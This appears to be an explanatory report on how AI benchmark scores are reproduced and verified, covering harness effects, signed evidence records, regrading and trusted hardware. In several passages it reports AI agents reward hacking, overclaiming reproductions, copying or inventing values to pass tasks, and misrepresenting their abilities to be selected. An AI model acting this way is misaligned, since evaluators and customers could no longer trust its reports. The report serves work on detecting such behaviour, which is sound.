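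The outside score matched OpenAI's once the setup was the same. But OpenAI may have quoted ARC Prize's run instead of making its own measurement, since ARC Prize published both numbers on launch day, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Reasoning effort also differed between the runs, but it probably doesn't explain the gap. The news site EconoTimes (2026) notes that the 62.7% came at maximum effort and the 99.9% at the lower "high" setting. The higher-scoring run was also cheaper, at $19,000 against $26,000.

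The Next Web's headline is unfair in one respect, because the 62.7% also came from a harness. The Standard harness suits comparisons between models because it gives them all the same minimal interface. The Provider Adapter is better for measuring what this model can do when its software retains its reasoning. Readers need to know which of the two produced a score, and they can't tell from "99.9% on ARC-AGI-3" alone.

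Two months earlier, OpenAI had run into the same problem in reverse, when the official score for GPT-5.6 Sol looked too low. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces the low score to the harness. With retained reasoning and compaction switched on, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. The harness still makes a difference with newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the Standard harness in November 2026, and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that it scored 100% with the Provider Adapter.

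Scores reported by harness makers can also differ widely from listed ones. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Anthropic's Opus 5 in the Strands harness, against a listed score of 30.16%. The harness may not account for the whole 70-point gap, because the two scores may come from different games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that, for earlier versions of the benchmark, the ARC Prize Foundation reported top scores only on private and semi-private tasks because developers can overfit to public ones.

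### Other reasons for a gap

Published and independent scores can differ for several reasons at once, as they did for OpenAI's o3. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems on which earlier models had scored under 2%. Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, tested the public release of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. It suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness or more computing power. The two scores also came from different versions of the benchmark, with 180 problems in OpenAI's and 290 in Epoch AI's. The model had changed too, because OpenAI tuned o3 for use in products after the December announcement.

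The 15-point gap between the scores is too large to be explained by chance. If both sets of problems were random draws from the same pool, the difference would have a standard error of about 3.7 points. But the two scores can't show how much of the gap came from the model, the setup or the problems.

LMArena ranks chat models by asking people to vote between two anonymous answers. In April 2025, Meta advertised a second-place ranking there for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick, which it had tuned to appeal to voters. The version that people could download ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it. Meta's announcement mentioned the experimental version, but a reader who missed that detail would have expected the downloadable model to do about as well.

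Rerunning an evaluation can fail to reveal a scoring mistake. The research group METR estimates how long a task an AI agent can complete, measured by the time a person would need. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which the agent gets credit through a shortcut instead of doing the work. Excluding those successes reduced the estimate to about 6 hours. Another laboratory using the same tasks and scoring rule could have reproduced the 13-hour estimate.

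Errors also occur on the outsider's side. The 80% that Artificial Analysis measured for gpt-oss-120b on Azure was too low because Azure was ignoring the reasoning-effort setting. Each cause of a gap calls for a different check:

| Cause | Example | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Different model | Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena | Compare exact model versions |
| Different setup | GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | Rerun with the developer's harness and settings |
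| Different task set | o3 on FrontierMath, in part | Compare scores on the shared tasks only |
| Chance | Two runs of one agent on SWE-bench Verified, typically 1.7 points apart | Repeat the runs |
| Error | METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 | Read the transcripts |

### How often published scores fail a check

These cases became well known because the gaps were large and the companies were famous. They can't show how often published scores fail, because that requires a count of all the checks, including those nobody wrote about because the scores matched. Four failures would be a 20% failure rate if outsiders had checked 20 scores, but 0.2% if they had checked 2,000.

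*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) has the best data on this so far. It covers about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so there was no second score to compare it with. That party was often an independent tester rather than the developer.

In 181 cases, more than one organization had reported the same measure for the same model and benchmark. The scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 94 of these cases, or 52%. This does not show that half of published scores are false, because Reuel and colleagues apply the same threshold to every benchmark and make no allowance for chance. On a 30-problem mathematics test, a difference of two problems exceeds the threshold. Many of the organizations will also have used different setups, and the models that several organizations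 test are probably not typical.

The figure suggests that two scores for the same model and benchmark disagree noticeably about half the time. Agent benchmarks, where the harness matters most, had the largest share of scores reported only by the developer, at 15.1%. The share for safety benchmarks was 0.8%.

### Agents as outside checkers

A fairer estimate would start from claims that nobody picked for being notable. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) did this for machine-learning research in general. They drew a random sample of 1,000 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and narrowed it to 100, split roughly equally by what the authors had released. They then had AI agents try to reproduce each paper's central result.

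Before any agent started, the team chose the experiment in the paper that needed the least compute while still supporting the main claim, and set its reported number as the target. The agent received the paper, the released files, the target and a limit on GPU time, but had to work out the experimental settings itself. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, then read the logs and graded the run from 0 to 10. A run counted as a reproduction if it scored 8 or above, and a run that copied its number from the paper scored 0.

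For 62 of the 100 papers, the target was a specific value. The agent's result had to fall within the authors' stated tolerance, or within 5% of the value if they stated none. For example, one paper reports 79.42% accuracy at classifying satellite images, so any result from 75.4% to 83.4% would match. Most of the other targets were baselines to beat or thresholds to reach.

This rule is much stricter for some papers than for others. One target is a robot-style success rate of 98.6%. The 5% margin would allow 93.7%, a result with more than four times as many failures. Another paper reports an accuracy of 94.57 ± 0.33. If the grader takes the 0.33 as the stated tolerance, the margin for that paper is 14 times narrower than the default, only because the paper reported its uncertainty.

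Each agent tried each paper once. The table shows the share of papers it reproduced:

| Agent | Code, data and weights released | No weights | No code |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 27% | 12% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 26% | 27% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 15% | 18% | 6% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 9% | 15% | 6% |

Overall, 73 of 400 attempts succeeded. The first column covers 34 papers and the others 33 each, so differences of a few points between agents mean little. The team left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, and stronger agents might do much better.

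Most of the failures are better evidence about the agents than about the papers. In 63 attempts, the agent wrote the method itself and never checked any part of it against the paper's numbers. Another 31 failed before producing a number. The unsuccessful attempts used only 29% of their GPU budget on average, so the agents usually gave up or declared themselves finished early. The computers caused some failures too. MiniMax-M2.7 couldn't install several papers' software because no prebuilt version existed for the cluster's type of processor.

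In 76 attempts, the agent followed the method faithfully but still missed the target. Some of those papers may be wrong, but no human repeated the experiments on the same cluster, so Salunkhe and colleagues can't separate the agents' mistakes from random variation, hardware effects or errors in the papers. For seven papers, a released configuration file or model description also gave a different setting from the one in the text.

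A single failed reproduction is weak evidence that a paper is wrong. Suppose 90 of 100 papers are right and 10 are wrong, and an agent reproduces 41% of the right ones and none of the wrong ones. It succeeds on 37 papers and fails on 63, including the 10 wrong ones, so a failure raises the chance that a paper is wrong from 10% to only 16%. At the 15% success rate for papers without code, the chance rises to about 12%. A success is much stronger evidence that a paper is right, provided the agent really ran the experiment.

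That proviso matters because the agents were poor judges of their own work. They claimed 128 successes, while the grader confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 reproductions, but the grader confirmed only 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed too few, reporting 19 when the grader confirmed 27. Measured against human reviewers, the grader had an F1 score of 0.82 (F1 combines the share of its positive verdicts that were right with the share of true successes that it found). If it made equal numbers of false positives and false negatives, about 13 of its 73 confirmations were wrong and it missed about 13 successful reproductions.

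People have done better under looser conditions. In a 2019 study that Salunkhe and colleagues cite, Edward Raff reported reproducing 162 of 255 papers (64%) without using the authors' code. The two studies used different papers and different standards of success, so the gap between 64% and the agents' 15% doesn't cleanly measure how far agents lag behind people. But it is a reason not to conclude that a paper can't be reproduced because an agent failed to reproduce it. Agents are cheaper than people. An attempt cost $12 on average and a confirmed reproduction $66, so a conference could afford to have several agents try every paper and have a person check the ones they repeatedly fail to reproduce.

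### What published results leave out

An outsider can match the original setup only if the authors describe it. Pape and colleagues tested inference engines and also surveyed how often researchers report which one they used. They searched more than 35,000 papers from five leading machine-learning and language conferences between 2023 and 2025, and used a language model to identify 9,018 whose authors had run open-weight models on their own hardware.

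Of these papers, 6,761 (75%) linked to code or a project page. 6,098 of the links led to GitHub repositories, of which 460 were deleted, empty or without any code. A file specifying the software environment was present in 3,860 repositories. That is 63% of the GitHub repositories, 68% of those that contained code, and 43% of all 9,018 papers, though the team did not inspect the 663 links that led elsewhere.

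The 43% figure is generous because the survey counted any such file, even one without version numbers. A replicator who installs from a file that lists vLLM without one gets whichever release is newest that day. Some of the largest gaps between engines came from the defaults of particular versions, so a replicator may need the exact version number. Of the 2,257 papers without code, only 820 (36%) named the inference engine in the text, leaving 1,437 that provided neither.

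Results published outside research papers seem to be less well documented. Reuel and colleagues checked for only a few basic details: the temperature and the maximum answer length and, for benchmarks that test agents, the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the agent. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one of these details, 95.6% lacked the maximum answer length and 93.9% lacked the temperature. For 180 pairings that both the developer and an outsider had reported, outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic details on average and developers supplied none.

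These percentages probably overstate how much developers conceal. The project gathers results from leaderboards, evaluation software and volunteers, so a detail in the appendix of a developer's report may never reach the database. Temperature is also becoming a poor test of openness, since some of the newest models don't let users set it. On the other hand, the list is lenient, since a result could pass without any mention of the hardware, the random seed or the inference engine.

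The project's website, the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*, asks developers for more useful details, including the reasoning budget, the harness and its version, the test set, the number of attempts and how context was handled. With that last detail, readers of the GPT-6 Astra announcement would have known which ARC-AGI-3 score they were looking at.

### What the guidance asks evaluators to record

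In May 2026, OpenAI published a playbook on what outside evaluators should record, and in July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a best-practice document on the same subject. The two guides overlap less than one might expect, partly because OpenAI had agents in mind and the Network excluded them.

| | OpenAI | The Network |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Whether the test compares systems, looks for the limit of a capability or tests safeguards | What the test measures and why |
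| System | Model, reasoning setting, tools, harness, safeguards | Model version, provider, known serving details, safeguards |
| Settings | How the evaluator drew out the model's best performance | Sampling settings, prompt templates, scoring setup, exact version of the code |
| Budget | Turns, tokens, retries, time and cost | Reasoning effort and attempts per question |
| Evidence | Checks for reward hacking, leaked answers, refusals and deliberate underperformance | Full logs of the model and the grader, with error bars |

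The Network's list is more useful than OpenAI's for reproducing a score, because OpenAI's has no entry for error bars, software versions or stored logs. But OpenAI's list fills a gap by covering token budgets. OpenAI cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59%, with no sign of leveling off. A score from such a test applies only to the budget used and is a lower bound on what the model can do.

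OpenAI also has an interest in the outcome. It argues that evaluators who want to know what a model can do should use the strongest credible harness, and it asks them to run OpenAI models at least once in Codex. The ARC-AGI-3 results support the general argument. But OpenAI also gives Codex as an example of a suitable shared harness for comparing different companies' models, and a harness that one competitor built around its own models is not obviously neutral.

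The Network recommends comparing early results with the developer's published score to catch a host that is serving a degraded copy of the model. This is sensible, but the suggested test is weak because it relies on the exploratory questions, and the guide suggests as few as two to five of them. If a healthy model answers 93% of questions correctly and a degraded one answers 80%, the degraded one will still get five out of five about a third of the time. Evaluators who look for bugs only when their score disagrees with the developer's will also miss errors that happen to make the scores match.

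The Network also suggests setting aside 20% to 30% of a benchmark for the reported result, so that the prompt isn't tuned on the questions that produce the final score. This is good practice for measuring what a model can do, but it makes outside scores harder to compare with published ones. On GPQA Diamond, it leaves between 40 and 59 questions and a standard error of about 6 points, so the result could agree with almost any plausible published score. Running the whole benchmark with the developer's prompt and no tuning is a better way to check a published score.

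Pape and colleagues ask for the name of the inference engine, an explicit request missing from both guides. Their other requests depend on how much the evaluator can see. Evaluators who run the model themselves should report the engine and its version, the exact model file, the number format, the hardware and how they handled the chat template. Those who use a company's endpoint should report the date, every setting they sent and any fingerprint they received. Those who go through a router should record which host answered each request and whether the router retried any.

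All of this is advice, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is closer to a rule, although companies choose whether to sign it. Its reproducibility requirement, which the Network's guide places in Appendix 3 of the Safety and Security chapter, covers only the most advanced models, which the EU considers a systemic risk. To check whether a developer has complied, an official would need to know the conditions and the margin for each score. For example, a developer could truthfully call either of ARC Prize's two results for GPT-6 Astra reproducible, even though they are 37 points apart.

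## Signed evidence records and what they can show

With a full list of settings, an outsider can attempt the same test, but they also need the files the test produced to check the original result. An evidence record links those files to the claim. If the evaluator signs the record digitally, anyone who receives it can check who issued it and whether it has changed since.

### A record for a score of 62%

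Suppose a developer claims that its coding agent, patch-agent 3.1, solves 62% of a 500-task benchmark, or 310 tasks in one run. AgentHub, a registry for agents proposed by Pautsch and colleagues, has a format for recording such a result. Each record is attached to one version of an agent, identified by the digest of its manifest, a file that describes the agent's abilities, permissions and dependencies. The record lists the method, inputs, outputs and any attestations.

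The developer fills in the record as the evaluation proceeds. Before the run, it fixes the agent's manifest, the harness, the container and the grader, and computes a digest of each. During the run, it saves the transcript, the files the agent left behind and the grader's log for every task. Afterwards, it computes a digest of each saved file, writes the digests into the record and signs it.

| Field | Invented entry |
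|---|---|
| Claim | 310 of 500 tasks solved in one run (62.0%) |
| Agent version and manifest digest | patch-agent 3.1, digest 4be1… |
| Method | Harness digest 0a93…, container digest 90c7…, grader digest d25a… |
| Inputs | Task set digest 77f0…, model name, temperature, random seed, 30 minutes and 4 GB per task |
| Outputs | 500 transcripts, 500 sets of final files and 500 grading logs, each with its digest |
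| Attestations (optional) | The developer's signature and an outside timestamp |

SHA-256, the usual method of computing a digest, turns a file of any length into 64 characters. If someone changes "failed" to "passed" in the log for task 217, the log's new digest will look nothing like the one in the record. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same digest.

Someone who can edit both the log and the record can change the log and then replace the digest in the record to match. Signing the record makes this harder. The developer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. Signing software uses the private key and the bytes of the record to produce a short string, the signature, which anyone can check with the public key. The check fails if the record has changed, and only someone with the private key can produce a new signature that passes.

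The person checking a signature has to get the public key from a trustworthy source. *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026), a draft standard for signing records of AI decisions, warns that a key included in the record doesn't prove who signed it, since a forger can include a key too. The date isn't proof either, because the signer chooses it. An outside timestamping service can sign the record's digest together with the current time, which shows that the record existed by then. If the developer edits and re-signs the record a month later, the old timestamp won't match the new version.

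### The in-toto format and the limits of a signature

in-toto is an open standard for signed statements about software. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a statement has four parts: the version of the format, a subject, a predicate type and a predicate. For the 62% claim, the subject would be the agent's manifest, the predicate type would identify the statement as a benchmark result, and the predicate would hold the claim, method, inputs and outputs. A separate envelope carries the signature.

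Software matches the subject only by its digest, and the name is an optional label. If the record is labeled patch-agent 3.1 but has the digest of the manifest for 3.0, it applies to 3.0. The standard doesn't specify what a benchmark result must include. A signed statement containing only "62%" would be valid, and so would one with no predicate.

Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, use this format to record which AI coding sessions produced a piece of software. They point out that a valid signature shows that a known signer produced the contents and that nobody has altered them since. It does not show that the contents are true or complete. A developer could count 20 failures as passes and sign the result, and the signature would still be valid.

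### Regrade, replay and rerun

Checking whether the contents of a signed record are right takes more work. An outsider with the saved files can run the grader again on the agent's output (regrade), repeat the deterministic steps from the model's saved text onward (replay), or have the model attempt the tasks again (rerun).

| Check | What the outsider repeats | Expected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Regrade | Only the grading | Exact, if the grader is ordinary code |
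| Replay | Everything except the model's text | Exact, if the environment is fixed |
| Rerun | The whole test | Statistical |

For the 62% claim, regrading should give the same 310 passes. Regrading catches miscounted results and logs that don't match the agent's work. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) regraded the saved output of five agents on 108 professional tasks from a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam. The graders gave the same verdict every time on the same files, but 2 to 9 of each agent's 15 to 24 recorded passes failed on regrading. If the graders are deterministic, the saved files or the graders' environment had presumably changed since the original grading. The team couldn't regrade 11 of the tasks offline.

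An evaluator who wants others to be able to regrade a run has to save everything the grader uses. Anyone looking for mistakes in the grader may need more. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) had two AI systems, Codex and Claude, review benchmark verdicts with and without screenshots. Without them, it reports, Codex changed 12 of its own verdicts and Claude changed 13, and each found only about half as many successes that the benchmark had wrongly marked as failures. If a language model does the grading, regrading means rerunning that model, and the result may not exactly match the original.

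A replay feeds the model's saved text back through the harness, runs the same commands in a fresh copy of the container, and compares the final files with the saved ones. If task 88's saved files include a fix that none of the recorded commands made, the log is incomplete or someone has changed the files. Web pages and the current time have to come from the record, since the live versions will have changed. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an example of the agreement to expect from deterministic steps. A script that scores methods for spotting agents with excessive permissions, without needing a model to generate text, reproduced its full output byte for byte on a fresh installation with every software dependency fixed.

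*Fixed-Key Typed Audit Programs for Reinterpretation-Resistant, Post-Seal Claim-Local Auditing* (2026) makes the same distinction for agents that answer questions from documents. It treats checking a stored bundle and running the agent again as separate tests.

A rerun of the test that scored 62% should match that score only to within the variation between runs, unless the evaluator has the weights and can recreate the original hardware and a deterministic engine. Scores on SWE-bench Verified typically have a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, so one new run should land between about 58% and 66%. A tighter check needs more runs of both the original test and the rerun, and a margin stated in advance.

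Results on individual tasks vary much more between runs than the total score does. Sediqin's team also examined public results from five agents on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with five runs of each. Depending on the agent, between 27% and 42% of the tasks had both passes and failures. A failed rerun of a task therefore doesn't show that the recorded pass was false. Sediqin and colleagues label a pass untrusted if the agent's results on that task vary. That label is useful to a customer who needs reliability, but if an agent passes a task in four of five runs, those four passes are still valid.

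### ClaimReceipt and sufficient evidence

The files a record needs depend on the claim. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *ClaimReceipt*, published in September, define this formally. Let $x$ and $y$ be any two possible executions of the test. Write $\text{claim}(x)$ for the true value of the claim in execution $x$, and $\text{kept}(x)$ for the evidence that the evaluator kept from it. The evidence is sufficient for the claim if

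$$\text{kept}(x)=\text{kept}(y)\quad\text{always implies}\quad\text{claim}(x)=\text{claim}(y)$$

Evidence is sufficient for a claim only if any two executions that leave the same evidence give the same answer to the claim. Zhu and Chang applied this definition to simulated hotel sales, in which an AI seller makes offers to a buyer with private preferences. One claim concerns buyer surplus, which is the room's value to the buyer minus both the price and the value of the buyer's best alternative. If a buyer pays $150 for a room they value at $200 and their best alternative is worth $30, the surplus is $20. A buyer with the same alternative who values the room at $220 could have the same conversation and pay the same price, but their surplus would be $40. Because the transcript fits both cases, it isn't sufficient for the claim about surplus.

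The record for the 62% score would have the same problem if it held the transcripts but not the hidden tests. One set of tests might pass 310 of the answers and another only 290. Storing the score wouldn't help, because the outsider wants to check it.

ClaimReceipt covers 12 claims. Eight are about a single sale, including whether it was completed, what the buyer's surplus was and how much profit the seller made. The other four are about the whole experiment: whether sellers responded to incentives as intended, whether the groups differed only in the feature under test, whether the results were stable, and whether the accounts were complete.

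| Evidence kept | Claims it determines |
|---|---|
| Final figures | 0 of 12 |
| Final figures and transcript | 0 of 12 |
| Generic signed receipt | 0 of 12 |
| Detailed receipt for each sale, including private data | 6 of 12 |
| Full ClaimReceipt record | 12 of 12 |

Zhu and Chang designed the format around these 12 claims, so the perfect score in the last row was guaranteed. The zeros are more informative because they show that signing a record doesn't make up for missing inputs. They also reflect a strict standard. ClaimReceipt requires the verifier to recompute the buyer's decision from the private data, so even a transcript that ends with an accepted offer doesn't count as proof of a completed sale.

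The researchers then ran their verifier on 1,392 records from one of their earlier studies, and its verdicts matched all five they had reached by hand. For example, it marked the original experiment invalid because the two groups had used different offer formats. In a controlled repeat, a set of restrictions on the seller had an estimated average effect of +37.6, but the 95% interval ran from −34.2 to 109.3, so the verifier returned "inconclusive".

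On replay, the verifier reproduced every step exactly for 600 records with scripted sellers. For the other 792, most of which involved a language model, it started from the recorded offer and reproduced everything after that, without having a model generate the text again.

Zhu and Chang also gave the verifier 11 records with deliberate faults and eight with harmless changes, such as reordered fields. It classified all 19 correctly, but the test was small. A verifier that misses one fault in five would still have about a 9% chance of catching all 11. Zhu and Chang designed the faults themselves, so real mistakes may be harder to catch.

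### A list of runs signed in advance

Even if the evidence for every saved run is sufficient, the evaluator may have left out the bad runs. ClaimReceipt therefore has the evaluator sign a list of all planned runs and the rules for retries and analysis before starting. Each run gets a ticket when it starts and a final receipt when it ends, whatever the result.

Zhu and Chang tested this with 30 new runs, using 15 buyers under two conditions. They signed the list and sent its digest to outside timestamping services, then issued the first ticket five milliseconds after the timestamps came back. The runs ended in 24 accepted offers and six rejections. Given all 30 final receipts, the verifier passed the experiment on coverage.

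The researchers then withheld the last receipt. The other 29 still had valid signatures and formed an unbroken chain, in which each receipt contained the digest of the one before. But the signed list had 30 entries, so the verifier returned INCONCLUSIVE_COVERAGE, withdrew its approval of the accounts, and blocked any report of the results. The check that both conditions had used the same procedure still passed.

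For the 62% claim, such a list would stop the developer from quietly dropping 20 failed tasks and reporting 310 out of 480, or 64.6%. The gaps would be visible, though an outsider couldn't tell whether they came from crashes or inconvenient failures. Gao (2026), in *AgentEval*, a system for assessing agents that act on stored data, offers a more informative result than "inconclusive". If $n_+$ of $N$ tasks are known passes and $n_?$ are unresolved, the score lies between

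$$\frac{n_+}{N}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{n_+ + n_?}{N}$$

With 310 known passes and 20 missing results, the pass rate is between 62% and 66%. This range holds only if the known results are correct, and it does not account for chance.

ClaimReceipt's coverage test was seriously limited in practice because one operator held all the local keys, including those for signing the list, issuing tickets and opening the private data. Only the timestamps came from outside. That operator could have started with a different set of runs and then signed a list of the favorable ones. The evidence also all comes from one simulation, and most of it from one family of small models.

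Outsiders also need to be able to understand the rules, because a specification that two readers interpret differently can't settle a dispute between them. When Zhu and Chang asked a language model to predict the verifier's verdicts from the written specification, 3 of 11 predictions matched. This is weak evidence, because the test was an unplanned follow-up with a single model.

### Seven faults

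The following table applies these methods to the 62% record, assuming the developer has signed the record and saved all the files it lists.

| Fault | Does the record reveal it? | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits the logs | Yes, if they do it after signing and don't have the key | An outside timestamp and a second log kept outside the harness |
| The developer omits runs | Only if it signed a list of runs beforehand | A public list and a final receipt for each run |
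| The developer makes private trial runs before signing the list | No | An independent evaluator and fresh tasks |
| The host substitutes another model | No, because the record has only the name the host gave | Hardware-backed evidence of which model ran |
| The grader is faulty | No, and regrading repeats the error | A review of the grader and the saved answers |
| The model saw the test questions in training | No | Private or newly written tasks |
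| The model changes later | Only if the manifest's digest also changes | Monitoring and a new test |

A log can also be false from the start. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) modified the coding harness aider to omit the model's reply from its log in 14 runs and to add an invented sentence in another 14. They had also given the harness a chain of digests to protect the log. The chain was valid in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the logs after the harness wrote them.

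Such gaps occur without intent to deceive. Dai's team found that SWE-agent, a widely used harness, had left some of the model's tool calls out of its logs in 19 of 28 runs. SWE-agent accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sends several, it rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection, so the saved log looks complete.

The researchers kept a second log outside the harness to find these gaps. It covered all traffic with the model, every program that ran and every changed file. They compared the two logs on 84 new runs, with rules fixed in advance. The comparison exposed 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms about invented text. The model provider's copies of all 708 requests and replies matched the second log byte for byte. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a log that outsiders can check without trusting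 the framework.

Private trial runs are harder to detect, and a proof in Zhao's paper shows why. Suppose two histories leave the same records, but the claim is true in only one. Any method of checking those records must return the same verdict for both, so a method that is never wrong must return "undecidable". A developer who ran the benchmark once and one who spent months tuning the harness on the same 500 tasks could submit identical records. Adding more digests and signatures to the submitted files can't distinguish the two.

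Signing a list in advance doesn't always prevent a developer from choosing its best run. The developer could sign and timestamp five lists in private, run the benchmark five times and reveal only the list for the best run. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of five runs typically scores about 1.7 points above the true average, so a 60.3% agent could appear to score 62%. A public registry that shows every list as soon as the developer signs it would expose this trick if the developer can't register under several names, but it wouldn't reveal the earlier tuning.

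Grading errors are common enough to matter. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that grading in seven of the ten agent benchmarks it assessed didn't reliably show whether the agent had succeeded. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) found that the scores of neighboring agents in the SWE-bench Verified top ten differ by less than the errors in the benchmark's tests.

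Saved transcripts can help find passes that an agent did not earn. Sediqin's team studied Agents' Last Exam and searched the transcripts for the source of each correct answer. They found that 10 of 21 recorded passes for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1 of 22 for Claude Opus 5, relied on values that the agent had copied or made up without doing the required work. Regrading the final files would have passed all of these answers again.

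Records can offer only limited protection against test questions in the training data. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) proposes sealing the expected answers so that the evaluation software could check responses against them but the development team could not read them. This would protect answers that are still private, but if the 500 tasks came from public bug reports, the fixes may already be online, and sealing them would make no difference.

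Software can help stop people from applying an old record to an updated system. Gao tested this by changing 48 copies of stored evidence, for example by altering the seed or linking the result to a different version of the test. A check of the files' digests accepted 36, because each file was still intact. AgentEval's full check also compared the links between the files and the test setup, and rejected all 48. The old result stays readable, but nobody can use it in a current report until the links match again. Even the full check can't detect when a hosted model changes but keeps the same name. A benchmark update may also require new runs.

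### Use so far

AgentHub's developers planned to finish their tests of evidence records by September 2026, then release a package of software and benchmarks and submit a longer paper. As of early December, they do not appear to have published any results from these tests.

In the original paper's search experiment, one method interviewed the candidate agents to gather evidence about their abilities before recommending one. It put the right agent first for 74% of the queries, compared with 83% for an ordinary text search, and took 101 seconds instead of about half a second. With only 24 queries, the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. But Pautsch's team noticed agents misrepresenting their abilities to be chosen, so an agent's own account is poor evidence for a capability claim.

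Signed benchmark results are still rare. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the evaluation services of three vendors and found that none of them signs its results. ECP's current software also produces unsigned reports, although its developers plan to add signatures.

Hugging Face, the largest public host of open-weight models, has a Community Evals feature that collects scores under version control and has each benchmark publish a file describing how to run it (InfoQ, *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking*, 2026). Hugging Face's documentation lists a cryptographic proof and the exact version of the test data as optional fields, so a score can appear without either. EvalEval, a project that collects evaluation results, adds a checkmark to scores that an organization submits through its own account. The checkmark confirms only where a number came from, as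 would a signature on the number alone. insidellms' *Verifiable Evaluation* describes a free tool that signs a whole folder of results with three commands.

### The burden on honest evaluators

Keeping signed records takes too little computing time to be an obstacle. ClaimReceipt added less than half a millisecond to each simulated sale, or 0.021% of the time the model took, and about 10 KB of data. Agents that work on long tasks need more storage. The second log in Dai's experiment needed at least 1.08 times as much space as the records it was used to check, and 2.78 times as much in the form the team stored.

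Most of the burden is human work. Someone has to decide which evidence each claim needs, write the rules for retries before the first crash, manage the keys and keep the old containers working. An honest laboratory that loses a disk will get the same "inconclusive" verdict as one that hides its failures. Zhao recommends reporting a lost log as a record-keeping failure, separately from the verdict on the claim. This is fairer, but the laboratory still has no verified score. A developer that tuned its agent privately can still satisfy every requirement.

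It makes sense to ask for more evidence when more depends on the score. Any evaluator can save the outputs, the grader and the result of each task, which is enough to catch most honest mistakes. A list signed in advance, a second log and an outside auditor are worth adding when a score decides a large purchase or whether a model crosses a regulatory threshold.

### Keeping test questions private

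Publishing the transcripts makes a score easier to check, but it also reveals the questions, and future models may train on them, which would spoil the benchmark. An evaluator can instead publish only the digests and give the encrypted files to an auditor. Short answers need extra protection because they can be guessed. If a file contains just the letter B, anyone can compute the digests of A, B, C and D and see which one matches. ClaimReceipt prevents this by mixing a long secret random number into each digest and storing that number with the encrypted original.

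The public can check much less when private data is withheld. When Zhu and Chang withheld it from their 30 runs, the verifier could still confirm that all the runs were present and had followed the same procedure, but it could not confirm any of the eight claims about individual sales. For a benchmark with secret tasks, outsiders could similarly confirm that 500 results exist but not that 310 are passes.

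An auditor can check a sample instead of everything. Suppose a developer's true score is 57%, but it records 25 failures as passes to reach 62%. If the auditor picks 50 of the 310 claimed passes at random after the developer has signed the record, there is a 99% chance that the sample includes at least one false pass, which a regrade would expose. The other tasks stay secret, even from the auditor. The developer must not know the sample in advance, and the benchmark's owner must either trust the auditor with those 50 tasks or replace them afterwards.

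## Proving which model produced a score

An auditor who regrades 50 saved answers must still trust the developer about which model wrote them. If the record names patch-agent 3.1 but a larger model did the work, the signature is still valid and the regrade still succeeds. A customer may worry instead that the tested model was genuine but the provider now serves a cheaper one. Both need a way to tie an answer to a particular set of weights. Trusted hardware, cryptographic proofs and independent recomputation can each provide this, but the resources they require differ greatly.

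### Running the test in a sealed computer

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and whose memory it encrypts. When the TEE starts, the chip computes digests of the loaded software and signs them with a key that is designed never to leave the chip. Someone elsewhere can check the signature with the hardware vendor's public key and compare the digests with those of published software.

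Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use TEEs to test a model when the developer won't reveal the weights and the auditor won't reveal the questions. The procedure has five steps:

1. The auditor writes the test code and questions and agrees on them with a regulator.
2. A TEE starts from a public software image, creates a new encryption key, and publishes the key with a signed measurement of the image.
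3. The developer and the auditor check the measurement. The developer then encrypts the weights, and the auditor encrypts the test, so that only this TEE can open them.
4. The TEE computes digests of the weights and the test, runs the test, and releases only the overall score.
5. It signs a statement that links the digests to the score, and publishes the statement in a public log.

A TEE can then serve the model to users. It compares the digest of the weights with the one in the log and shuts down if they differ. Each reply comes with a signed statement linking the weights, the prompt, the reply and the audit score. This lets the user check that the reply came from the audited model, but the user sees only a digest of the test and has to rely on the auditor and the regulator for the test's quality.

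The auditor supplies the questions, so the developer can't rehearse on them in private. A signed list of runs could not prevent that rehearsal. The paper's pseudocode needs one fix before anyone builds the system from it. Its last signature covers the two digests but not the score, so someone could attach a different score to genuine digests.

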